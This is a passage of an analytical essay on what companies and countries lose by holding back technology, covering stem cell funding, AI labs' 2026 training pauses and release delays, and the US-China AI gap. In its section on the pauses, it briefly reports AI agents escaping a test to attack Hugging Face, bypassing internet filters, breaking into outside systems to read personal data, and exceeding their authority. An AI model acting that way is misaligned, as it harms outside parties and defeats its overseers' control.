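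The rivals did not match American restraint, and they gained nothing that mattered. That was partly luck, since nobody in Congress knew that oil prices were about to quadruple. A larger Boeing aircraft might also have sold better than Concorde did, although it would have faced the same limits on where it could fly fast. The case therefore offers little evidence about what a country loses by giving up something valuable. It is better evidence that forecasts of such losses can be wrong, because in 1971 experienced people were sure that the United States was handing a major industry to Europe.

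### The limits on stem cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing lines of these cells, but not for creating or studying new ones. The motive was ethical, because scientists derived the cells by a method that destroys a human embryo a few days old (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). The case bears only on what happens to a country that holds back in a promising field while others carry on, since Bush was not responding to a fear that the research might kill large numbers of people.

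Britain, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and China carried on under more permissive policies than the United States, while Germany and Italy were stricter in some respects. American restraint was also partial. Scientists could still work on new stem cell lines with private or state money if they kept this work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. The limit on federal funding still hindered research, because mouse cells had contaminated most of the older, eligible lines and made them of little use for treating patients.

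*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect using citations to 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy. It counted how many later papers by American and by foreign scientists cited them each year, as a rough measure of how much new research built on the early discoveries.

American science might have been losing ground to other countries anyway, so the researchers used 51 important papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, as a comparison. RNA interference was also a 1998 breakthrough in the same broad area of biology, and Americans had pioneered it too, but no government had restricted it. If American scientists fell further behind foreigners in stem cells than in RNA interference, the difference was probably due to the policy.

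American follow-on research was about 51 per cent below the level expected from the comparison in 2001, 59 per cent below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below it from 2004 to 2007. The year-by-year estimates reach their lowest point in 2003 and then rise, and by 2007 the study could no longer detect a gap.

Output from the 25 leading American research universities fell in 2002 and 2003 but then returned almost to the expected level, while other American institutions recovered only in part. The leading universities could raise money elsewhere. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but was unaffected after that, which suggests that some scientists avoided the limits by working with people in countries without them. State governments helped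 little at first, because none paid out research money until December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

### How far to trust the estimate

The large fall in 2001 is hard to attribute to Bush's policy. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers from 2001 began before he announced it. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the election of 2000, when officials stopped considering grant applications that scientists had already submitted. That may explain some of it, but a fall of half in the first year seems too fast for uncertainty about funding alone. Foreign laboratories may simply have been growing quickly. Only five of the 16 stem cell papers had a lead American address, compared with nearly three-quarters of those on RNA interference, so the two fields were less alike than they first appear. However, the American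 share of follow-on research had been similar in both fields before 2001, which supports comparing them.

The lack of a detectable gap in 2007 also does not show that there was none, especially with so few core papers. Citation counts can miss research that goes in a wholly new direction. The pattern of a sharp fall followed by a partial or full recovery is more reliable than any one year's figure. It also holds when the comparison group is neighbouring papers in the same journals instead of papers on RNA interference.

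By these figures, the US setback lasted about six years, and the worst of it about three. American scientists caught up before President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009, largely by using money and partners that the policy still allowed. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous technology would have to block those too, and the setback would then probably last longer.

Catching up is also easier in published science than in a market. An American laboratory that missed two years of stem cell research could read what foreigners had discovered and continue from there. By contrast, Biogen was still trying to develop its own process for human insulin in 1981, three years after the failure at Porton Down, when Genentech already had its agreement with Eli Lilly.

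## What AI companies gave up after warnings, and what their competitors gained

AI companies sell competing products, as Biogen and Genentech did, and replace them every few months. If one company holds back, its rivals could win its customers almost at once. The industry should therefore be a good place to look for the losses that critics of public warnings predict.

### Two chatbots kept back in 2022

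Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT about half a year later, on 30 November. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic explained that it had preferred to use Claude for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers once the model's lead over publicly available ones had narrowed. Amodei said in later interviews that he had not wanted to set off a race, and that the decision had been expensive.

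Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot did not prevent a race, and Anthropic may have hastened it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT after its staff heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had not announced that it was holding back, and OpenAI apparently did not know, so OpenAI had no public restraint to match. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms slow down together only if each can see soon enough what the other is doing.

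Google had chatbots too. In March 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had refused to let two researchers release one, saying it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. The researchers left and founded their own chatbot company. Shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers could hurt Google's reputation more than a small company's. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said in December 2025 that the company had invested too little and had been scared to release something that said silly things. Google also made most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a good chatbot might replace those results.

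None of this was a response to a public warning of mass death. Google was worried about embarrassment, and Anthropic's founders had already been afraid of AI for years.

OpenAI's gain was large. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months. Anthropic at first admitted only users it had approved, and the general public did not get access until Claude 2 in July 2023, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. A company as small as Anthropic might not have had enough computers to serve 100 million people in 2022, but its chatbot could have become the famous one. This is probably the best commercial example for critics who care more about conscience than about public warnings.

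OpenAI held on to its popularity better than its technical advantage. By April 2026 Google's best public model matched OpenAI's on a widely used index of test scores, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Anthropic grew by selling mainly to businesses. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* put Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) at $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion in July.

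### The six-month pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

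No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He thought the letter lacked technical detail and did not present this as agreement with it. OpenAI kept building products around GPT-4. In the same six months, Google merged its two AI laboratories and announced that it was training Gemini, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and Anthropic released Claude 2.

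Nevada records show that Musk registered a company called X.AI on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter he signed came out, though he is often said to have founded it afterwards. He introduced the company in July and released its first chatbot in November. He had no model close to GPT-4, so he would have given up nothing in a pause and gained time to catch up. He may still have been sincere, because someone in a trust dilemma can want everybody to stop and still prepare to race in case others don't.

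The letter was among the best-known public warnings about AI. It probably changed what politicians and journalists talked about, but it fails almost completely on the first of the four questions, because there is little sign that it changed what any laboratory trained.

Fear of AI has had a clearer effect on who builds it. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and later that year he and Musk helped found OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders all left OpenAI to start a company that would put safety first. Their reasoning, according to Vox, is that a company can lead on safety only by building advanced models itself. Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. These founders may have made the industry more careful, but they also added three competitors to it.

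### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, just as the letter's six months ran out, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. Except in extreme emergencies, the promise did not depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under this version, the company would no longer pause AI development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while others went ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic said it worried that the least careful developers would then set the pace.

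Anthropic's new rule adopts the critics' argument, though Anthropic is the company they most often accuse of ignoring it. The argument has some support in models of racing, where a leader can be careful without falling behind only while its lead lasts. A company that accepts the argument will not hold back alone if doing so would make it lose the race, so the critics have less to fear from it. The rule's weakness is that Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is and how serious the danger is.

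Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI later included the altered promises in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that the list also included $500 billion of computing deals and the use of Claude for a quarter of the company's research. Calvin argued that Anthropic's staff would have been outraged if OpenAI had done the same. He has a point, although breaking a promise after giving notice is better than breaking it in secret.

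In June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI work. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in to want its competitors to stop. That suspicion is fair if the pause binds everyone, because the pause would protect whoever was selling the best product when it began, but the suspicion doesn't apply to a company that stops alone.

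### What the companies held back in 2026

Within months of Anthropic's change of policy, the industry was holding back more than it ever had. The causes were mixed.

| Company | What it held back | When | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Test results: the model could find and exploit software flaws |
| OpenAI | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Incident: its agents attacked another company |
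| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks in the summer | Incident: its models broke into outside systems |
| OpenAI | Most work with its most capable models | From late September | Incident: an agent got round its internet restrictions |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Test results: the model exceeded its authority |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | November to January | A stricter security requirement, and concern about risk in general |

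General concern about AI was one of the immediate causes only in the last case. In the others, the companies had seen a particular model do something alarming. An incident or test result gives a company a reason to stop even without a public warning, though earlier warnings may have made staff quicker to look for problems and take them seriously.

### Mythos

Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model in February 2026. On 7 April it announced that the model was too dangerous for general release because it had found severe weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. About 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, got access so they could repair their software first. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* expressed caution about a company praising its own product, but described the participation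 of competitors such as Google as a sign that the threat was credible.

Some observers suspected other motives. R&D World thought a shortage of computing power had probably also shaped the decision, since AI companies were rationing chips that spring and Anthropic's service was often down. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" was becoming a way of saying "most powerful". Mint noted that Anthropic would eventually charge the partners five times as much for Mythos as for its previous best model. Anthropic may have had all of these motives, but a company short of chips could have raised the price for everyone instead of turning almost everyone away.

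In October Amodei answered Calvin by listing nine decisions, including the delay of Mythos, that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei had an obvious interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but he was also telling future shareholders, shortly before selling them shares, that he had given up an advantage.

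Mythos's lead over rival models varies by test. On a hard set of programming problems, Mythos scored 77.8 per cent and OpenAI's best public model 57.7. On a mathematics competition the scores were 97.6 and 95.2, and on a test of graduate-level science Mythos was only 0.2 points ahead of Google's model. Anthropic ran its own tests and compared an unreleased model with released ones, which overstates its lead if competitors also had better unreleased models. The technologist Ramez Naam combined many tests and found that Mythos put Anthropic only narrowly ahead of OpenAI, according to thezvi's blog post *Claude Mythos #3*.

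Anthropic's sales figures for that spring show no clear loss from withholding Mythos. Its annualised revenue had already risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by early April. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives its revenue for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives its growth as 145 per cent in the second quarter and 45 per cent in the third. The first-half revenue and second-quarter growth imply sales of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, although customers could not buy Mythos for most of the second quarter.

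Growth slowed only after Mythos went on general sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter. He blames several models that customers disliked, restrictive rules about keeping users' data, and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Releasing Mythos in February would not have directly fixed any of these problems. It might have won customers who would have been likely to stay, but nobody has produced figures that would show this.

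Competitors responded in different ways. Meta released a capable model to the public the day after the Mythos announcement, but Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth on its index. OpenAI said it would also limit a cybersecurity product it was developing to a small group of partners. This is some evidence that OpenAI, the largest competitor, was willing to match this kind of restraint, perhaps because it did not want to be blamed for the first major AI-assisted break-in.

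Amodei also argued that the four months gave businesses time to strengthen their defences. But according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that it did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August. It still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

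A second pause followed in late September. The Press Trust of India, summarising OpenAI's report, wrote that on 20 September an agent in training had got past its internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped most other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools, and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

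OpenAI showed restraint in these decisions, because it could have continued. But an agent that exceeds its authority is also a faulty product, and a business that gives such an agent access to its accounts may sue the supplier. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

Anthropic suspended some tests and some of its riskier training after similar trouble. Its share prospectus describes four models that reached live outside systems because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that one of them found a stored password, gained administrator control of another organisation's system and read personal data.

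Contrary to what critics would expect, the company that issues warnings can be the one that benefits from a rival's caution. In the third quarter, when OpenAI made its first pause, thezvi thought OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, he judged it clearly the best product available and expected it to remain so until OpenAI's 6.2 models arrived. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have been better than Opus 5.5, OpenAI's restraint gave Anthropic some extra weeks with the best product.

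### The delay announced on 30 November

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph on Anthropic's delay in which Amodei says the company decided its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Alignment means getting a model to behave as its makers intend. In its October prospectus, the company had mentioned only protection against theft. Either it added reasons between October and November, or it gave investors the reason that sounded most like an ordinary business concern.

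A requirement to protect the model weights addresses a more specific concern than a general fear of AI. It also serves the company's commercial interests, because whoever steals the weights gets the product without paying for the research. Commercial self-interest explains work on alignment less well, even though a better-behaved model is easier to sell, so concern about risk in general probably contributed to that work too.

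HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of people from building new models to security and monitoring. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) describes this wait, which doesn't apply to safety work, as an experiment that Amodei wants to lead to a legal speed limit. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic had paused new general releases until it could better detect misuse.

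The delay seems at odds with the prospectus, which thezvi took to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. He also noted that the company expected to lose to its competitors unless it could get AI to do much of its own research. Both documents can be accurate if Anthropic thinks it can withstand a six-week delay but not an open-ended slowdown. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, defended this as rational. He reasoned that if a company believes it is likelier than its competitors to get AI right, stopping alone is a bad bet unless it thinks disaster is nearly certain, but every AI company can believe this about itself.

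### Whether anyone can check

The blog Tech Trenches calls it "a pause you cannot see" because outsiders will be no better able to check the new start date than the old one, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blogger makes the same complaint about the 14-day rule, because Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which may continue, and what counts as research that makes models more capable, which may not.

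Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training for one group of models and would be spending the time on later stages anyway. This is the most damaging possibility, because a gap already in the timetable is not restraint. A third reader replied that an employee would probably expose a pretence on this scale. That is plausible for a company whose researchers have publicly resigned over safety, but it does not verify that the restraint is real.

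The outsiders best placed to verify the delay were staff from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and left before the training was due to begin. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit permanent outside evaluators with the same access as employees. In a later post on Amodei's second essay, thezvi says the companies are not giving quite that much access, partly to protect trade secrets. Joy also expected trade secrets to be an obstacle when he proposed inspecting nanotechnology firms.

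Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The timing is embarrassing for Amodei, who had just asked the industry to slow down, but it is poor evidence that the delay is fake. Those models were finished or nearly finished when the delay began, and a late start in November affects the products of 2027.

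### What the delay may cost

For the same reason, nobody could measure the commercial cost of the delay when Amodei announced it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives an idea of what the company fears, though companies have every reason to list whatever might go wrong in such a legal document. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned that precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful competitors. The company also told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind.

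More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft of the prospectus, in which the company called a continuous series of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whether or not it has new products to sell.

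Six weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate come to about $7.8 billion. Anthropic would lose only a fraction of that in a six-week delay, because customers would keep buying its older models. It would lose the extra revenue the new model would have earned, plus the revenue from any customers who switched to a competitor and stayed. The loss could be small if Anthropic still had the best product when the new model was due, but much larger if a competitor had just overtaken it.

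Google is the obvious candidate for a competitor that gained from Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Amodei's critics cite these releases as proof that only Anthropic was slowing down. They do show that Google had not slowed its releases, even though its leaders had publicly agreed with the call for a slowdown in September. But Google must have begun training those models well before November and would have sold them whatever Anthropic did, so any gain from the delay itself would come later.

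Leads in this industry also tend to be short. None of the three largest sellers has stayed in front for long, according to Yeni Şafak, and prices are falling fast. A competitor that gains six weeks may hold the advantage only until the next release. The delay would then cost Anthropic money without deciding who wins, unless AI soon starts improving itself so quickly that an early lead becomes permanent. Amodei thinks this may be possible in the near future, so if he is right, six weeks could matter a great deal.

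### The share price

Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company had sold its shares at $83 on 19 November and that they opened 34 per cent higher. WPXI reports that they rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the second essay.

That rise is very weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. A leading index compiler was adding Anthropic to its share indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that track them to buy. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier. At most, the rise shows that the news did not frighten investors enough to outweigh everything else affecting the price.

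AI shares fell the week in September when the heads of several companies called for a general slowdown, Connor Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma and thinks the stock market pushes each of them to go faster.

Anthropic's shareholders have less power to pressure the company than most shareholders do. According to the prospectus, a company organised by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the business generally chooses a majority of the directors. Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose. These arrangements make it easier for the founders to exercise restraint against investors' wishes, and also to reverse that decision later.

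### Restraint at double speed

METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR found the staff interviews hard to interpret, and Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate is still more credible than Anthropic's own, because METR's researchers saw internal data and did not work for the company.

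If the estimate is right, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. If Anthropic stopped all research for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks, compared with 104 if it had not stopped. Even at the bottom of METR's range, it would make about 60 weeks' worth. The real delay should reduce progress by less than this, because it affects only the first stage of training one model, and other research continues.

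This arithmetic compares Anthropic with its own past, but its competitive position also depends on how fast its rivals are moving. METR's figure covers only one company. If Google and OpenAI are getting a similar boost from their own models, they gain more from each week Anthropic gives up than they used to.

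## Whether slower American AI development would give China the lead

When an American AI company holds back, most of the customers it might lose go to other American companies. But politicians in Washington worry more about China. At the national level, critics claim that alarm about AI leads the United States to slow its whole industry, and that China then takes the lead.

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's first essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson objected to a national moratorium and said AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the laboratories should answer for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) summarised Reuters reports of both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Trump has said that "whoever wins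 AI, wins", according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Later in September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in 2025 that winning the race would keep the United States the dominant power of this century. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, he estimated the American lead at perhaps three to six months. By June 2026 he had left the job and estimated the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying, "So really, every month counts." Nvidia's Jensen Huang has warned that China is only "nanoseconds behind", but he proposes selling it more Nvidia chips so that its developers keep using American technology.

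Amodei's version is narrower than Sacks's, which leaves no room for even a short delay. Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the democracies slowed by more than that. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible through stricter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Anthropic had already argued, in a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must stay ahead and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage.

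Amodei and Sacks agree that the lead matters, but Amodei thinks the United States can give up some of it for safety. Whether he is right depends on how long the lead is and how quickly a slowdown would shrink it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, American companies built every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

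Individual scores are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6, with a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. American models went from 130 in June 2024 to 150 in August 2025, so this six-point interval corresponds to about four months of progress. Averaging over many models reduces this error, but it can't correct for a bias that affects most Chinese models, such as training to do well on the tests.

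Estimates for 2026 differ on whether the gap is shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months, NDTV reported. Later in 2026, after new restrictions on Chinese laboratories, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said the gap might grow to nine months. At the time, the best American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese model scored 47.

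The gap between American and Chinese AI is more useful measured in months than in test scores when deciding how long the United States can safely wait. Some people argue from percentages that China has almost caught up. Qi cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. But a small difference in scores can represent many months of work if the test has become too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

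The size of the measured lead also depends on which date is used for each model. Epoch AI uses the public release date, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds two months to the American lead to account for this. For example, IAPS, an American think tank, expected a Chinese model to match Mythos by February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. That would be eight months after Mythos went on general sale, but a year after Anthropic first had a model of its class.

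These figures describe how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long China will take to reach today's American level, which nobody can measure and which depends on future chips, talent and methods. Amodei's limit requires the second period, which can be longer or shorter than the first, as Gan's model showed.

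### What copying is worth to China

A gap of seven months is surprisingly small, given how much less computing power Chinese companies have. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, that difference alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.

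To distil a model, a laboratory sends it a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. American companies have to teach their best models by expensive trial and error, and a laboratory that distils those models gets some of the results cheaply. In one study that Hindustan Times describes, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

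The 13-month estimate implies that each doubling of computing power is worth about three and a quarter months, because a sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. The 6.5 months from distillation are worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

ChinaTalk estimates that drafting saves China more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only one form of it. Followers can also buy specialised training data for far less a few months after the leading laboratories do, learn which methods have worked, and perhaps steal secrets. The analysis concludes that without drafting, China would be about 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

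The evidence for the value of distillation is thin. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of its R1 model, which are also among the institute's main evidence. Ordinary training would have needed several times as much computing power to match the distilled models on a test of graduate-level science, and hundreds of times as much or more on a mathematics test. Because the results vary so much between tests, the effect on a model's general abilities is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's best guess is that ordinary training needs several times as much computing power as distillation, which is not enough of a difference to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

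"Several times" could mean a threefold saving, worth about five months by the rule above, or a sixfold one, worth about eight and a half. The 13-month figure is also uncertain. If the American advantage in computing power were tenfold instead of sixteenfold, the lead before any copying would be about 11 months.

The published estimates also support one another less than they appear to. 80,000 Hours repeats the Institute for Progress's figures. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan has also written for the institute, so his estimate is hardly an independent check.

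Another problem is that distillation is only one possible explanation for why the observed lead is seven months instead of the predicted 13. Clever Chinese engineering could also explain the difference, as could a rule that overstates how much computing power matters. ChinaTalk doubts the engineering explanation because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers too. This is a good reason to think that China does not innovate faster than the United States overall, but Chinese innovation could still help close the gap.

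### A cut in computing power or automated research

ChinaTalk applies these estimates to two kinds of American policy. One limits how much computing power companies can use for development, or how much they can use AI to do AI research. The other lets them keep building but makes them wait longer before releasing a model. ChinaTalk concludes that under the first kind of policy, the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it.

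Under the doubling rule, if all American laboratories gave up half their computing power, they would lose one doubling, or about three and a quarter months. They would lose less than half their ability, because each step forward takes several times as much computing power as the last. How much of the lead remains depends on how copying works. Copying might always recover half of the lead that computing power provides, or it might always be worth a fourfold increase in chips.

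| Share of American computing power given up | Remaining advantage | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

A cut of half would therefore leave the United States ahead on either assumption. A cut of three-quarters might not, but the last column is probably too pessimistic, because a Chinese laboratory that had caught up would have little left to copy.

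Unlike a single cut, a cap on growth could have a cumulative effect. If American laboratories froze their computing power while Chinese laboratories doubled theirs every year, the United States would lose about another three months of its lead each year. The policy might seem tolerable when Congress passed it but prove disastrous three years later, unless China remained short of chips.

In this calculation, the American lead depends only on the ratio of the two countries' computing power, so doubling China's would shrink the lead as much as halving America's. It is therefore hard to see why some critics of a slowdown also favour selling China more chips. 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while he worked at the White House. Selling chips may have other benefits, such as keeping foreign developers dependent on American suppliers, but someone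 who objects to losing even a month of the lead should also consider the months lost through chip sales.

The rule can't show how limits on automated research would affect the American lead. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that using AI to speed up AI research made at most a noticeable difference, but expected it to matter much more within a few years. The leading companies have the best models and the most chips to run them on, so automation could widen their lead even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same. An American limit would then mostly keep the lead from growing, and would shrink it only if Chinese laboratories succeeded in automating their own research. According to Hindustan Times, some Chinese researchers doubt that laboratories used to distilling would have the sophisticated infrastructure this takes.

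### A six-month delay in release

ChinaTalk expects that delaying the release of American models would roughly preserve the real American lead, or even widen it. If learning from released American models saves China about six months, and American companies keep each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose roughly six months' worth of new models to learn from.

According to that analysis, China's best models are about seven months behind the best American models on sale and nine months behind the best models inside American companies. Suppose American companies waited an extra six months before releasing their models. If Chinese laboratories did not depend on American releases at all, they would be one month behind the models on sale and still nine months behind the internal ones. If they depended on those releases completely, they would stay seven months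 behind the models on sale and fall 15 months behind the internal ones. The actual gaps would probably be somewhere in between.

Cutting American companies' computing power thus reduces their lead in the models they can build, while delaying releases reduces their lead in the models they can sell. During a delay, Chinese models would compare much better with the American ones on the market, and some customers might switch. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that most of it would go to China, whose laboratories also lack the chips to serve many customers. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

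ChinaTalk points out that withholding models from release doesn't slow the growth of their abilities, so it is not pacing. It would give companies time to test a model before criminals could use it, but not more time to prevent an accident inside the company. It would also give spies more time to try to steal the most valuable models from company servers.

### How much Chinese progress is borrowed

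People who build models object to the idea that China depends on copying for several reasons. Drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, Beren (2026) explains in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that laboratories mostly use distilled data to get a model started. The big gains come later, when the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, and another model's answers are a hindrance at that stage. He suspects that Chinese laboratories prefer distillation because hiring people to write examples is slow and expensive. If so, losing access to American models would slow them down and raise their expenses more than it would limit what they can build.

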